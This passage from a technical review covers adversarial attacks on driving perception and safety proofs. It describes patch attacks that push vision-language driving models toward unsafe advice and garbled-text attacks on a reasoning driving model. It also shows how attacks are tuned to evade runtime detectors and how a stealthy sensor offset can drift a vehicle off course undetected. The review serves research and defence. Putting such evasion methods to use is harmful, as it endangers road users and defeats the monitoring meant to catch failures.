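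In five simulated scenarios, Sadeghi and colleagues tested two planners with a tracker that deletes an object after one second without a detection. They first tuned the system until 100 random samples of a real detector's typical errors caused no collision in any scenario. By the 3/N rule, 100 samples without a collision support an upper limit of only about 3 per cent on the failure rate. The search found a failure in every scenario. The table gives the results for a version of the score that penalizes long disappearances.

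| Scenario | Missed detections | Mean position error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 63 of 473 | 0.55 m | 0.88 |
| Following a car that overtakes | 35 of 709 | 0.05 m | 0.98 |
| Overtaking with oncoming traffic | 2 of 341 | 0.21 m | 0.97 |
| Right turn | 6 of 813 | 0.14 m | 0.98 |
| Left turn | 1 of 384 | 0.12 m | 0.97 |

Most of the harmful sequences scored higher than 99 per cent of the real detector's results on recorded drives. The errors were concentrated when another vehicle was close. Some shifted the vehicle's detected position a little at a time, so the tracker followed it to a false position.

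These results do not contradict a proof based on γ, since neither planner had such a proof and the error from missing a vehicle exceeds any useful γ. But they show that a high average score cannot replace γ, because an average doesn't indicate when the errors occur.

Sadeghi and colleagues inserted the errors directly into the planner's input and did not test whether a patch or laser could produce them. Producing them physically would probably be difficult. When they made small random changes to the harmful sequences, many no longer caused a crash, so an attacker would need the precision that Zhang and colleagues consider hard to achieve. For the same reason, random testing could easily miss these failures. Sadeghi and colleagues could not show whether the total probability of such errors was above or below an acceptable limit.

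### Closed-loop tests of newer driving systems

The review by Zhang and colleagues does not cover end-to-end driving systems, in which a network turns sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking commands. These systems may not produce a separate distance estimate to compare with γ, and they may have no separate tracker to filter out brief errors.

Many attacks on end-to-end driving systems are evaluated in open loop: researchers score the path planned for each recorded image, but the car never follows it. In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) made nearly invisible changes to images. In open-loop tests, these changes caused the driving agent TransFuser to plan unsafe paths in 88 per cent of common scenes, and another agent, SimLingo, to do so in 87 per cent of daytime scenes. The attack needs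 access to part of the target network, and each altered image took about 6.7 seconds to compute, which is too slow to alter live video frame by frame.

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, ran closed-loop tests of three attacks in the CARLA simulator. Two agents, TransFuser and InterFuser, drove a 1,130-metre route in dense traffic at 20 steps a second. The attacks affected the cameras but not the other sensors. One attack imitated the blur that sound causes in a stabilized camera, another added false objects through small pixel changes, and the third imitated the coloured stripes that electromagnetic interference causes.

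The driving score is the percentage of the route that the agent completes, multiplied by a penalty for each violation: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light, with milder penalties for some others. A score of 60 on a completed route therefore means one collision with a vehicle, and 36 means two. The table shows the strongest version of each attack.

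| Agent and attack | No attack | Every image | Every 4th | Every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser, blur | 100 | 0.1 | 18 | 36 |
| TransFuser, false objects | 100 | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60 |
| TransFuser, interference | 100 | 0.3 | 100 | 21.6 |
| InterFuser, blur | 74.2 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70 |
| InterFuser, false objects | 74.2 | 50 | 35 | 42 |
| InterFuser, interference | 74.2 | 60 | 12.6 | 100 |

Blurring about two images a second was enough to make TransFuser hit two vehicles. This seems to conflict with the idea that an attack must always be continuous, although that idea comes from systems with separate trackers.

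The score can also understate a loss of safety. Without an attack, InterFuser drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, but it had no violations. With every 11th image blurred, it finished the route but ran a red light, and its score fell by only about four points. Across all attacks and strengths, 29 of 36 attacked runs included at least one violation, while the two runs without an attack had none.

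Five of the 36 attacked runs scored at least as well as the run without an attack, and more frequent interference was not always worse. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the distortion covers something important. They used one route and report a single result for each setting, so some differences may be due to chance. The large effects of continuous blur are more convincing than the exact order of the other results.

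*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* tested three vision-language models, which describe a camera image in words and recommend an action. In the first CARLA scenario, the car drives at 30 km/h towards a crossing with a pedestrian on it, and a one-square-metre patch on a bus shelter is meant to make the model recommend accelerating. In the second, the car travels at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier, and a larger patch on a billboard is meant to make the model recommend turning towards the barrier. The attacks were black-box, and each patch took about 6,000 queries.

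| Model | Unsafe advice, no patch | Unsafe advice, crossing | Unsafe advice, motorway | Pedestrian mentioned, without and with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 73.1% | 79.2% | 92.3%, 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 71.8% | 75.6% | 89.7%, 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 68.4% | 81.7% | 94.6%, 48.2% |

The percentages are shares of frames, sampled every half second. The longest run of unsafe advice averaged between 6.2 and 7.8 frames, or more than three seconds. That is much longer than the one-second memory of the tracker Sadeghi and colleagues used.

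At the crossing, LeapVAD gave unsafe advice in 68.4 per cent of frames and mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2 per cent. The two figures total 116.6 per cent, so it did both in at least 16.6 per cent of frames. Mentioning the pedestrian therefore did not guarantee safe advice. The study identified mentions by searching for keywords, including "crossing", so it may have counted some frames in which the model had not recognized the pedestrian. It measured recommendations rather than collisions, and tested the patches only in simulation.

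The same group then studied whether a patch designed for one of these models also works on the others (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*). Patches worked in 78.5 to 89.1 per cent of frames on the model they were designed for and in 64.7 to 79.4 per cent on the others, keeping 73 to 91 per cent of their success rate.

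A designer who wants to use a second model as a check on the first cannot rely on different architectures alone to make their failures independent if both models use the same camera. Even with the lowest of these figures, 78.5 and 64.7 per cent, both models would fail together in at least 43 per cent of frames if they processed the same images. Without a patch, Dolphins and LeapVAD would err together in only about 0.2 per cent of frames if their errors were independent.

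*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) attacked two versions of Alpamayo, an NVIDIA driving model that writes out its reasoning and plans a path. The attack left the camera images unchanged and corrupted the text instructions with odd capitals, scrambled words and typing errors. A γ for perception would not cover this attack, because the error enters through the text.

The closed-loop simulations covered 50 recorded scenes. An attack counted as successful if, over several consecutive steps, the car strayed clearly further from its reference path than it did with clean text. Attacks succeeded in 72 per cent of scenes with the first version and 48 per cent with the newer one. The open-loop rates were lower, at 33.6 and 11.5 per cent, even though the attacker could try many corruptions in those tests and keep the most harmful, whereas each closed-loop step used a single random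 corruption.

The two tests measure success differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, Teymoorianfard and colleagues note that small early deviations can build up over a drive, which an open-loop test cannot capture. The written reasoning was also a poor guide to the path, which sometimes changed a lot when the reasoning changed little, and vice versa.

Not every deviation causes a crash. In the open-loop tests, successful attacks on the first version's path raised its collision rate by 5.8 percentage points, to 15.6 per cent. A simple program that corrects spelling and formatting before the text reaches the model made the attacks much less effective.

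### Does a successful attack refute the proof?

Researchers disagree about what attacks on single components mean for safety. Zhang and colleagues write that a successful attack on a component does not necessarily harm the whole system. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested three object-hiding attacks against four detectors in a complete system with tracking, planning and control. It identified limitations that keep such attacks from strongly affecting driving. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that a sensing failure matters only if it stops the vehicle from complying with a verifiable safety model.

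The opposing argument is that the proof assumes no error exceeds γ, and this assumption is false if someone can reliably cause a larger error in conditions the proof is meant to cover, even if the car doesn't crash. Sadeghi and colleagues come close to this position when they call for worst-case analysis because sampling depends on an error model that engineers can never fully trust.

Part of the disagreement depends on where in the system γ applies. Suppose γ is 2 metres. If it limits the error in the camera's distance estimate, a patch that adds 15 metres refutes the assumption. If it limits the error in the fused distance, the same patch moves the estimate by 4 centimetres in the earlier example, and the assumption still holds. A test on a camera alone therefore can't refute a bound on the fused estimate. Only 4 of the 59 attacks in the review were tested under fusion, so most have this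 limitation. The missing tests don't support the bound either, and the object that Cao and colleagues designed is direct evidence against relying on fusion.

Evidence from complete systems is most useful for estimating how dangerous known attacks are to a particular vehicle. It gives weaker support for a proof, because an attacker can learn from failed attacks. For example, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* identified the limitations of earlier attacks and then used its model of the complete system to develop a new one, SysAdv.

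The case against the proofs is logically sound, but its evidence also has gaps. The closed-loop studies of 2026 ran in simulation with attacks inserted in software, and they measured driving scores, recommendations or deviations from a path. None measured how many metres a physical attack shifts the fused and tracked estimate that a conventional controller would use. That measurement would show directly whether an attacker can exceed a γ set for the whole perception system.

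## Detecting an attack while the system runs

A proof that assumes an error of at most γ could still protect a vehicle under attack if the vehicle detected any larger error and switched to a safe action in time. The vehicle cannot measure its perception error without knowing the true distance or position, so an anomaly detector looks for side effects of a large error, such as two sensors that disagree or an object that jumps between images. Zhang and colleagues explain that many attacks leave such traces because the attacker cannot control the error precisely or sustain it from frame to frame.

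### Agreement between sensors

A simple check compares two sensors and raises an alarm if their readings differ by more than a threshold. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) takes its threshold from the largest difference observed between GPS and the car's own sensors. Engineers often choose γ this way, and the threshold shares its weakness. An attacker can also cause any error that stays below the threshold without raising the alarm.

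*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) compares the manoeuvre that satellite positions indicate with the one that a model infers from motion-sensor data and 12 camera frames. In simulated attacks, both models that were tested detected every case in which false satellite signals showed a stationary car moving. Of 60 attacks on a moving car, one model detected 53 and the other detected 56.

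When two sensors disagree, the vehicle still has to determine which one is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that a disagreement at a single instant may not be enough to tell, and suggests using consistency over time as further evidence.

Two sensors can also report the same false object. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) simulated an attack that adds a false object to the camera image and a matching cluster of lidar points in the same place. Khan inserted both into the sensor data, so the test does not show how hard it would be to align a real projector and laser.

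### Consistency over time

In the braking example, an attacker adds 15 metres to the estimated distance to a stationary obstacle. If the whole error appears between two images a tenth of a second apart, the obstacle seems to move at 150 metres per second, which any check on motion should reject. If the attacker builds the error up over three seconds, the obstacle seems to drive away at 5 metres per second, which is normal for a car in traffic.

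*All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) studies vehicles that share what they detect. It compares the objects detected in successive lidar scans by dividing the number present in both scans by the number present in either. This similarity was about 0.8 without an attack and often well below 0.3 under three standard white-box attacks. However, these attacks are not designed to keep false objects in place from one scan to the next.

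The AD² detector by Sahu and colleagues also uses consistency over space and time. They argue that adapting an attack to a detector may take too much computation for a real-time system, but this does not apply to a printed pattern, which the attacker can optimize for weeks in advance.

### Physical plausibility

Other checks use physics to test whether a reading could have come from a real object. Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorGuard*, developed one against roadside mirrors that make a lidar report an object where there is none. Every false point lies behind the mirror as seen from the lidar, and since the mirror is opaque, no direct echo could have come from there. The false object is also dimmer than it should be, because the light reflects off the mirror on the way out and again on the way back:

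received power = ρ² × (power without losses at the mirror)

Here ρ is the share of light that the mirror reflects. A mirror that reflects 80 per cent leaves 64 per cent of the power.

MirrorGuard finds large flat surfaces, checks the points behind them over several scans and removes the false ones before they reach the detector. On nine recordings of the attack by Yahia and colleagues, it removed 96.31 per cent of the false vehicle's points and kept 99.99 per cent of the 22.9 million other points. It took 59 milliseconds per scan on average. In simulation, a car without the defence stopped for the false obstacle and was hit by the car behind. With MirrorGuard, the same attack caused no stops or crashes.

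The attack in the recordings was designed without this defence in mind. The threat model used by Bouferroum and colleagues includes an attacker who knows every parameter, but their defence covers only attacks that meet certain conditions. The mirror must be large enough to look flat to the lidar and bright against its surroundings. The false object must appear within a limited depth behind the mirror and stay in view for several scans. An informed attacker would look for a mirror that breaks one of these conditions.

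### Unfamiliar inputs and false alarms

Some detectors measure how much an input differs from the training data. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a monitor that flags new kinds of objects and unfamiliar behaviour by known ones. The monitor identified previously unseen scenes in a first evaluation, but that evaluation was qualitative and produced no detection rate.

An unfamiliar input does not necessarily cause an error. A car may measure the distance to a fallen tree correctly even if its training data contained no fallen trees. An error on an input that looks familiar is more dangerous. For example, if an attack hides a pedestrian, the car may see what looks like an ordinary empty road.

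False alarms limit how sensitive any detector can be. *LSRE* (2025), a system that detects risky traffic situations rather than attacks, raised false alarms in 8.29 per cent of frames during 30 minutes of normal simulated driving. Filtering the warnings over time reduced this to 0.98 per cent. At ten frames a second, the filtered rate would still average one false alarm every ten seconds.

Even an accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose attackers target one drive in 10,000, and a detector catches 97 per cent of attacks but also raises an alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary drives. Over 10,000 drives, it would raise about 100 false alarms and one correct alarm.

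### Attackers who know the detector

Detection rates can fall sharply when the attacker designs the attack around the check. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on drones that follow a person. Such a drone maintains its distance by keeping the box around the person the same size in the image. A pattern printed on an umbrella makes the tracking network draw a smaller box, so the drone flies closer.

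Xie and colleagues tested two versions of the pattern against published checks. They optimized the original only to shrink the bounding box, and the adapted version to shrink it while keeping its size and movement plausible. PercepGuard checks whether the box has moved like a pedestrian over the last ten frames. VOGUES compares the box with the output of a separate detector and checks the person's pose over time.

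| Check | False alarms in ordinary tracking | Original attack detected | Adapted attack detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

VOGUES still detected about half of the adapted attacks, but it also raised an alarm in 66.3 per cent of cases with an ordinary umbrella, so an alarm was weak evidence of an attack. Xie and colleagues had to rebuild part of VOGUES, and the original might do better. A third check, VisionGuard, compares the drone's motion with a prediction from its recent motion. It missed the attack at every threshold, even those at which ordinary tracking triggered an alarm, although the test used only one short simulated sequence of an attack and one of ordinary tracking.

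Evading the checks reduced the attack's success only slightly. Against one tracking network, its success score fell from 78.7 per cent to 76.8 per cent when the pattern had to evade PercepGuard, and to 69.4 per cent when it had to evade VOGUES. The attackers had complete knowledge of the tracking network, and they tested the adapted patterns on recorded video and in simulation, not on a drone in flight.

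### A limit on every detector

These results do not show whether a better detector could catch the adapted attacks. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) points out that definitions of a stealthy attack usually refer to one type of detector, and that another type may find the same attack. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) uses a definition that covers every possible detector.

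They assume, as the safety proofs do, that the perception error is at most γ near the normal operating point when nobody interferes. The attacker wants to drive the system out of its safe region without causing noticeably more alarms than usual. An attack is η-stealthy if every detector, at every moment, satisfies

P(alarm under attack) ≤ P(false alarm) + η

If η is 0, no detector does better than guessing. If η is 0.05, a detector with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent raises an alarm in at most 10 per cent of attacks.

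Let P be the probability distribution of the whole history of readings without an attack, and Q the distribution with one. The attack is η-stealthy if

KL(Q‖P) ≤ log(1/(1 − η²))

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(Q/P) over histories drawn from Q. It measures how much evidence of an attack the readings contain, and it is zero if P and Q are identical. For η = 0.05, the limit is about 0.0025.

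The proof uses the same inequality that limited how far an attack could raise the failure rate of a conformal bound. Here it implies that the probability of an alarm rises by at most the total variation distance between P and Q. That distance is at most √(1 − e^(−KL)), which is at most η when the condition holds.

### How one centimetre becomes two metres

A simple system shows how an attacker can satisfy this condition. Let x be a vehicle's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, with

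x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t)

Without steering, any deviation grows by 10 per cent per step. Suppose the controller sets the steering input u to −0.6 times the reported position. Without an attack, the reported position is the true position x(t), so x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) and the deviation halves at every step.

The attacker subtracts an offset s from each reading. The offset starts at 0.01 metres and grows by the same factor as the vehicle's own deviations, so s(t+1) = 1.1s(t). The reported position r = x − s then follows

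r(t+1) = 1.1x(t) − 0.6r(t) − 1.1s(t) = 0.5r(t)

The reported position behaves exactly this way in normal operation, so the only trace of the attack is a one-centimetre jump at the start. The controller keeps r near zero, so the true position x = r + s drifts as s grows. After 56 steps the offset s is 0.01 × 1.1⁵⁶, or about 2 metres.

Suppose random disturbances, such as gusts of wind, also move the vehicle at each step, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. If perception is otherwise exact, the initial jump gives a KL divergence of 0.01²/(2 × 0.1²) = 0.005, and η is about 0.07. The attack can therefore raise any detector's alarm rate by at most about 7 percentage points, however long the detector collects data. If the attacker starts with a jump of one millimetre, η falls to 0.007 and the offset takes 80 steps to reach 2 metres.

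A system that diverges faster is more exposed because the attacker needs less time. With a growth factor of 1.5 per step, an offset of one centimetre grows to about 2 metres in 13 steps. If the factor were 0.9, an offset that followed the system's own dynamics would shrink. The attacker would have to keep adding to it, which would leave evidence at every step.

In a nonlinear system, a closed loop that converges quickly performs well in ordinary operation but also makes the attack harder to detect. The offset cancels only approximately, so the reported history drifts slightly from a normal one. A fast closed loop corrects this drift, as it would any other small disturbance, before much evidence builds up. The effect does not appear in this linear example because the offset cancels exactly.

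Accurate perception has a similar effect. For linear systems, Khazraei and colleagues' limit on the evidence grows with γ, so more accurate perception (a smaller γ) gives the attacker a stronger guarantee of stealth. Designers could choose less accurate perception to weaken that guarantee, but the system would then perform worse when nobody attacks it.

Khazraei and colleagues also simulated a car keeping its lane at 25 metres per second. The attacker shifted the camera images and falsified the heading measurement, starting with an offset of 0.001 radians. In their model, this pushes the car sideways by 2.5 centimetres a second, or 0.75 metres in half a minute, which may be enough to leave a motorway lane. The simulation used two detectors, each with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. One tested the size of each discrepancy, and the other added discrepancies up over time. Over 1,000 runs,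 neither raised more alarms during the attack than before it.

### What the attacker needs

The theorem assumes an attacker who knows the system's dynamics and can replace its sensor data. Each false image must look as if the camera had recorded it from the false position, and the other sensor data must be consistent with it. Khazraei and colleagues write that physical spoofing, such as injecting lidar points, may not achieve this for images. They expect the attacker to alter the camera's firmware or driver, or to intercept its connection to the controller. A person with a printed patch or a lamp has much less control, so the theorem does not imply that roadside attacks can evade every detector.

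The theorem proves that suitable false images exist when its conditions hold, but gives no general method for computing them. A system that does not meet them may still be vulnerable. Khazraei and colleagues expect systems that are stable without control to be safer, but leave the formal analysis to later work.

### What a trusted sensor changes

Suppose the vehicle in the lane example has a second position sensor that the attacker cannot influence, with an error of at most 0.5 metres. If perception is exact when there is no attack, the two readings then differ by at most 0.5 metres. An alarm that sounds whenever they differ by more than this is never false, and it always sounds by the time the offset exceeds 1 metre, at step 49. More generally, if the trusted sensor's error is at most β, the attacker can cause an undetected error of at most γ + 2β.

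This bound holds under attack, unlike a γ measured in ordinary traffic. A proof could do better still by using only the trusted sensor, with a bound of β. However, a suitable sensor is hard to find. Printed patches and false lidar echoes do not affect inertial sensors, which Nagata and colleagues use to check a lidar's position estimates. But sound can disturb these sensors, and Zhang and colleagues cite a laboratory attack that disturbed them with high-power pulsed lasers. Inertial sensors also measure only the vehicle's own motion, so they cannot reveal a hidden pedestrian.

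*Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (Tian, Li and Zhong, 2026) combines trusted sensors with small, deliberate manoeuvres to detect attacks. In the paper's simulation, an attacker falsifies a drone's satellite and lidar positions without triggering a standard detector. The drone then adds accelerations of up to 2 m/s² that the attacker does not expect. Its trusted inertial sensors and barometer measure the resulting motion, and the false positions gradually become inconsistent with those measurements. The method detected a weaker attack on the satellite receiver after 1.7 seconds and on the lidar after 4.6 seconds, and a stronger attack after 0.7 and 1.4 seconds respectively.

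In the lane example, the attacker subtracts an offset from the true reading, so the reported position still responds correctly to every extra manoeuvre. The manoeuvres alone would therefore not expose the attack. Detecting the offset requires comparing the reported position with a trusted sensor's reading.

Trust in a sensor also depends on its software. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) studies hidden lidar malware that an attacker activates remotely with a modulated signal. It recommends protecting the sensor first, with measures such as signed firmware, and comparing it with other sensors as a second layer of defense. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) uses alerts from an imperfect detector and can run perception on a chosen subset of the sensors, without assuming that any particular sensor is safe.

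### Falling back at speed

An alarm helps only if the vehicle can do something safer than continue. In *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a system detected a malicious software update within 0.03 seconds and restored a trusted version 0.002 seconds later. In another test, a backup perception module took over after tampering, and the car still stopped at a stop sign. The system checks whether its software has changed, so it would not detect an adversarial patch on the sign. The backup module might misread the sign too.

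A drone can sometimes manage without the suspect sensor. In *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025), the drone replaces false altitude readings with predictions from a physical model and returns to a safe height. These predictions become less accurate over time, but the climb or descent may be short.

A car on a motorway has no equally simple option. Stopping from 30 metres per second (108 km/h) at a gentle 2 m/s² takes 15 seconds and 225 metres, and the car has to stay in its lane throughout. If it ignores its cameras and holds a heading that is off by one degree, it ends up almost 4 metres to the side, which is more than the width of a typical lane. Braking at 6 m/s² reduces this to 1.3 metres but gives the driver behind much less time to react.

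Detection also takes time, and a proof has to include that delay. If the detector needs τ seconds, a car at speed v travels vτ metres before the alarm. The braking car would have to start braking that much earlier on every approach, in case an attack began at the worst moment. At 20 metres per second, a half-second delay adds 10 metres, and the 4.6-second delay from the drone simulation would add 92 metres.

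*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) simulates a fallback that slows the car when perception becomes unstable, without needing to identify an attack. When the car ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3 per cent of motorway runs ended in a collision. Together with the controller's other safeguards, the fallback reduced the risk of collision but did not eliminate it.

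False obstacles triggered emergency braking in 41.8 per cent of motorway runs. In 72.6 per cent of these cases the obstacle lasted less than 0.3 seconds, so a rule that ignores such brief detections would prevent most of the false braking. But at 30 metres per second, the same rule would let the car travel 9 metres towards every real obstacle before it reacted. An attacker could also keep the false obstacle in place for longer, or trigger the detector to make the car slow down in fast traffic.

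## Proofs that include the attacker in their assumptions

A detector can help only after an attack has begun. Some researchers instead include the attacker in the proof's assumptions, so that the vehicle chooses commands that are safe whether or not anyone is interfering. Such a proof assumes a limit on what the attacker can change. Engineers then calculate the largest perception error possible within that limit, rather than relying on a bound γ measured in ordinary traffic.

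The limit can apply to the change in each pixel or measurement, the area a patch covers, or the number of sensors that report false values.

### A limit on every pixel

The aircraft that Rober and colleagues drove off a simulated runway had no protection against altered images. Their defence, GUARDIAN, assumes that an attacker changes each pixel by at most ε, and it checks every steering command before the aircraft carries it out.

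GUARDIAN starts from the image it receives, which an attacker may have altered. If no pixel has changed by more than ε, the original image is within ε of the received one. The original can't be identified, so GUARDIAN calculates what the network could output for any image within that distance.

There are far too many such images to run the network on each, so network verification passes ranges of values through the network instead of single values. For example, a neuron might compute max(0, 3a − 2b) from two pixels, a and b. If the received values are a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, the output is 0.7. With ε = 0.1, a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.3 and 0.5, so the output lies between 0.2 and 1.2. Repeating this for every neuron, layer by layer, gives a range that must contain the network's estimate for the original image. The range is often wider than necessary, because the calculation can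 combine extremes that no single image produces. GUARDIAN uses a more precise method called CROWN, which bounds the network's output above and below with linear functions of the pixels.

The network also makes errors on unaltered images. If e is the largest of these errors, then

lowest estimate − e ≤ true state ≤ highest estimate + e

For example, if e is 1 metre and the estimates for all the possible originals range from 3 to 7 metres, the aircraft is between 2 and 8 metres from the centreline. GUARDIAN in effect calculates a new error bound for every image, and the bound is wide only where an attacker could change the network's estimate a lot.

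The filter then uses reachability analysis, which gives every state x a value V(x). The value is zero or more if some choice of commands can keep the aircraft on the runway despite any permitted disturbance. For a proposed command u, GUARDIAN calculates

Φ(u) = the lowest V at the next step, over all possible current states and disturbances

If Φ(u) is zero or more, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise, GUARDIAN replaces it with the command that maximizes Φ.

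The safety theorem also requires that, near the edge of the safe set, the same direction of steering helps in every possible state. A right turn helps if all the aircraft's possible positions are near the left edge of the runway, but no single turn helps in every position if they stretch from one edge to the other. Both ε and e must therefore be small enough to prevent this. GUARDIAN has to check the condition while it runs because the spread of possible states depends on the image.

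In the taxiing test, GUARDIAN kept the aircraft on the runway from the same starting point and with the same limit, ε = 0.021. Between 233 and 236 metres along the runway, some possible positions were already over the edge, and the filter applied the sharpest right turn available. The real aircraft was still on the runway, and the turn moved every possible position in the safe direction. Rober and colleagues also simulated 100,000 other trajectories that fitted the altered images, and all stayed on the runway. Each step took about 0.032 seconds to calculate, well within the 0.1 seconds between images.

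A second test shows the benefit of a bound that varies with position. A simulated vehicle followed a circular route inside a 10-by-10-metre square and estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. The attacker changed each distance by up to ε = 0.05 to make the vehicle seem closer to the centre, so that it drifted outwards. GUARDIAN kept the vehicle inside the square, but a standard reachability filter, which assumed the estimate was correct, did not. When most of the landmarks lay along one diagonal, the same ε caused larger errors in some places, and GUARDIAN kept the vehicle farther from the boundary there.

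Rober and colleagues also compared GUARDIAN with three filters based on barrier functions, in a test with a single state variable. When they raised ε from 0.1 to 0.2, the measurement-robust filter by Dean and colleagues could no longer find a command that met its condition. The other two guaranteed only that the system would stay inside an enlarged version of the safe set, while GUARDIAN still kept it inside the original set.

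These test problems are small. The runway images have only 128 pixels, and the aircraft has three state variables. Reachability analysis usually needs a grid of states, and with 100 values per variable, three variables require a million grid points and six require a trillion. The theorem also covers only systems with one control input, although Rober and colleagues could split the vehicle in the second test into two such systems.

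The proof still depends on two numbers it does not establish, e and ε. The error e is a bound of the same kind as γ, for unaltered images, and has the same statistical limits. Engineers also have to know ε. If they choose 0.021 and an attacker changes pixels by 0.03, the theorem no longer applies. A larger ε would cover more attackers, but it would also widen the range of possible states and make the controller more cautious when nobody is attacking.

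### Attacks that continue indefinitely

*Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) had already combined network verification with control theory. It studies a cart that moves back and forth to keep a pole upright. A network chooses the push on the cart, and the attacker may change the measured angle of the pole at every step, indefinitely.

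Their algorithm looks for a range of readings that the system never leaves. For a candidate range, network verification bounds the commands the network can give. The equations of motion then bound the readings those commands and the attack can produce. If the new readings all fall inside the candidate range, the proof is complete, because the same argument applies at every later step. If not, the algorithm widens the range and tries again until it succeeds or the range exceeds what is safe. Dean and colleagues' proof deals with the same circular dependence between perception and motion.

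An older method, which describes the network only by how steeply its output can change, certified the system against attacks of up to 0.014 degrees. The new method certified it against attacks 5.3 times as large, about 0.07 degrees, if the pole was allowed to lean by up to 0.7 degrees.

The experiment also shows that random testing reveals little about such attacks. Wang, Weng and Daniel applied random changes of up to 0.07 degrees for a million steps, and the pole never leaned by more than about 0.07 degrees. They then designed a sequence of changes of the same size, timed to match the system's natural rhythm, like pushes that make a swing go higher. Within 50 seconds the pole leaned by 0.44 degrees, 29 standard deviations from the average in the random test.

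In this example the attacker changes the measurement directly, so ε and γ are the same quantity. The certificate covers every sequence of errors below about 0.07 degrees, but it gives no evidence that an attacker couldn't cause a larger one.

### Conformal prediction with an attacker

Ordinary conformal prediction fails under attack because an attacked drive is not exchangeable with the recorded ones. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) notes that changes too small to see can drastically reduce how often the bound holds. Robust versions restore the guarantee for every attack up to a stated size.

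Most of these proofs use the two-step argument that *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) sets out. First, the ordinary bound holds for the unaltered input with probability at least 1 − δ. Second, whenever the ordinary bound holds, an enlarged bound holds for every altered version of that input within the attacker's limit. The enlarged bound therefore holds under attack with probability at least 1 − δ.

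Suppose a conformal γ of 2 metres holds on 95 per cent of ordinary drives, and network verification shows that changes of up to ε can move the distance estimate by at most 3 metres. The true distance is then within 5 metres of the reported one on at least 95 per cent of drives, even under attacks of up to ε. The car from the earlier braking example would start to brake at 48.3 metres instead of 45.3. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a method of this kind, which uses network verification to maintain the guarantee.

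In a closed loop, engineers would also have to show that the 2-metre bound holds wherever the attack can push the car.

Other methods limit the effect of an attack without network verification. Randomized smoothing runs the network on many copies of the input with random noise added and averages the results, because the average cannot change abruptly. This is slow, but *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* reduces the number of copies to one. Another method uses networks whose output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses them to enlarge the bound, and also to determine how often the ordinary bound would still hold under attack. The second result covers all values of ε at once, which helps engineers who don't know how strong an attack to expect.

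In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) calibrate the bound on inputs they have attacked. They found that, with a suitable calibration attack, the bound holds at close to the target rate over a range of attack strengths. The method is simple, but an attacker could choose a strength outside that range.

All these methods calculate how far an attack can shift the result, as *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) points out. That paper, on detecting intruders in computer networks, instead bases the result on features that the attack cannot change, which makes the guarantee exact. For a car, the difficulty would be finding such features in a camera image.

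### Why patches and false points exceed a small ε

A black sticker on a white part of a road sign might lower a pixel's brightness from 0.9 to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a change 38 times the ε in the taxiing test. In the earlier example of a heat lamp in front of a thermal camera, a pedestrian's brightness fell from 170 to 22 out of 255, a change 28 times that ε. If a lidar attacker puts a false point at 10 metres on a beam whose real echo comes from 40 metres, the measurement changes by 30 metres, whereas the landmark test allowed a change of 0.05.

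Engineers could set ε to 1, which would cover any change to a camera image. But every possible image would then be within ε of the received one. The network could have produced any output, so GUARDIAN would have no information about where the aircraft was.

It is also hard to say which attackers would be limited to a small ε. Someone who can alter a camera's data by 2 per cent can usually replace it entirely. Researchers often choose a small ε so that a person would not notice the change, but nobody inspects each image in a moving car. The limit is more convincing for weak disturbances that nobody controls, such as sensor noise or image compression, and it covers even the most harmful combination of these small changes.

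### A limit on the area of a patch

Certified defences against patches assume a limit on the patch's area rather than on the change in each pixel. The attacker may print anything on the patch and place it anywhere. Many of these defences mask parts of the image, because a patch has no effect once a mask hides it.

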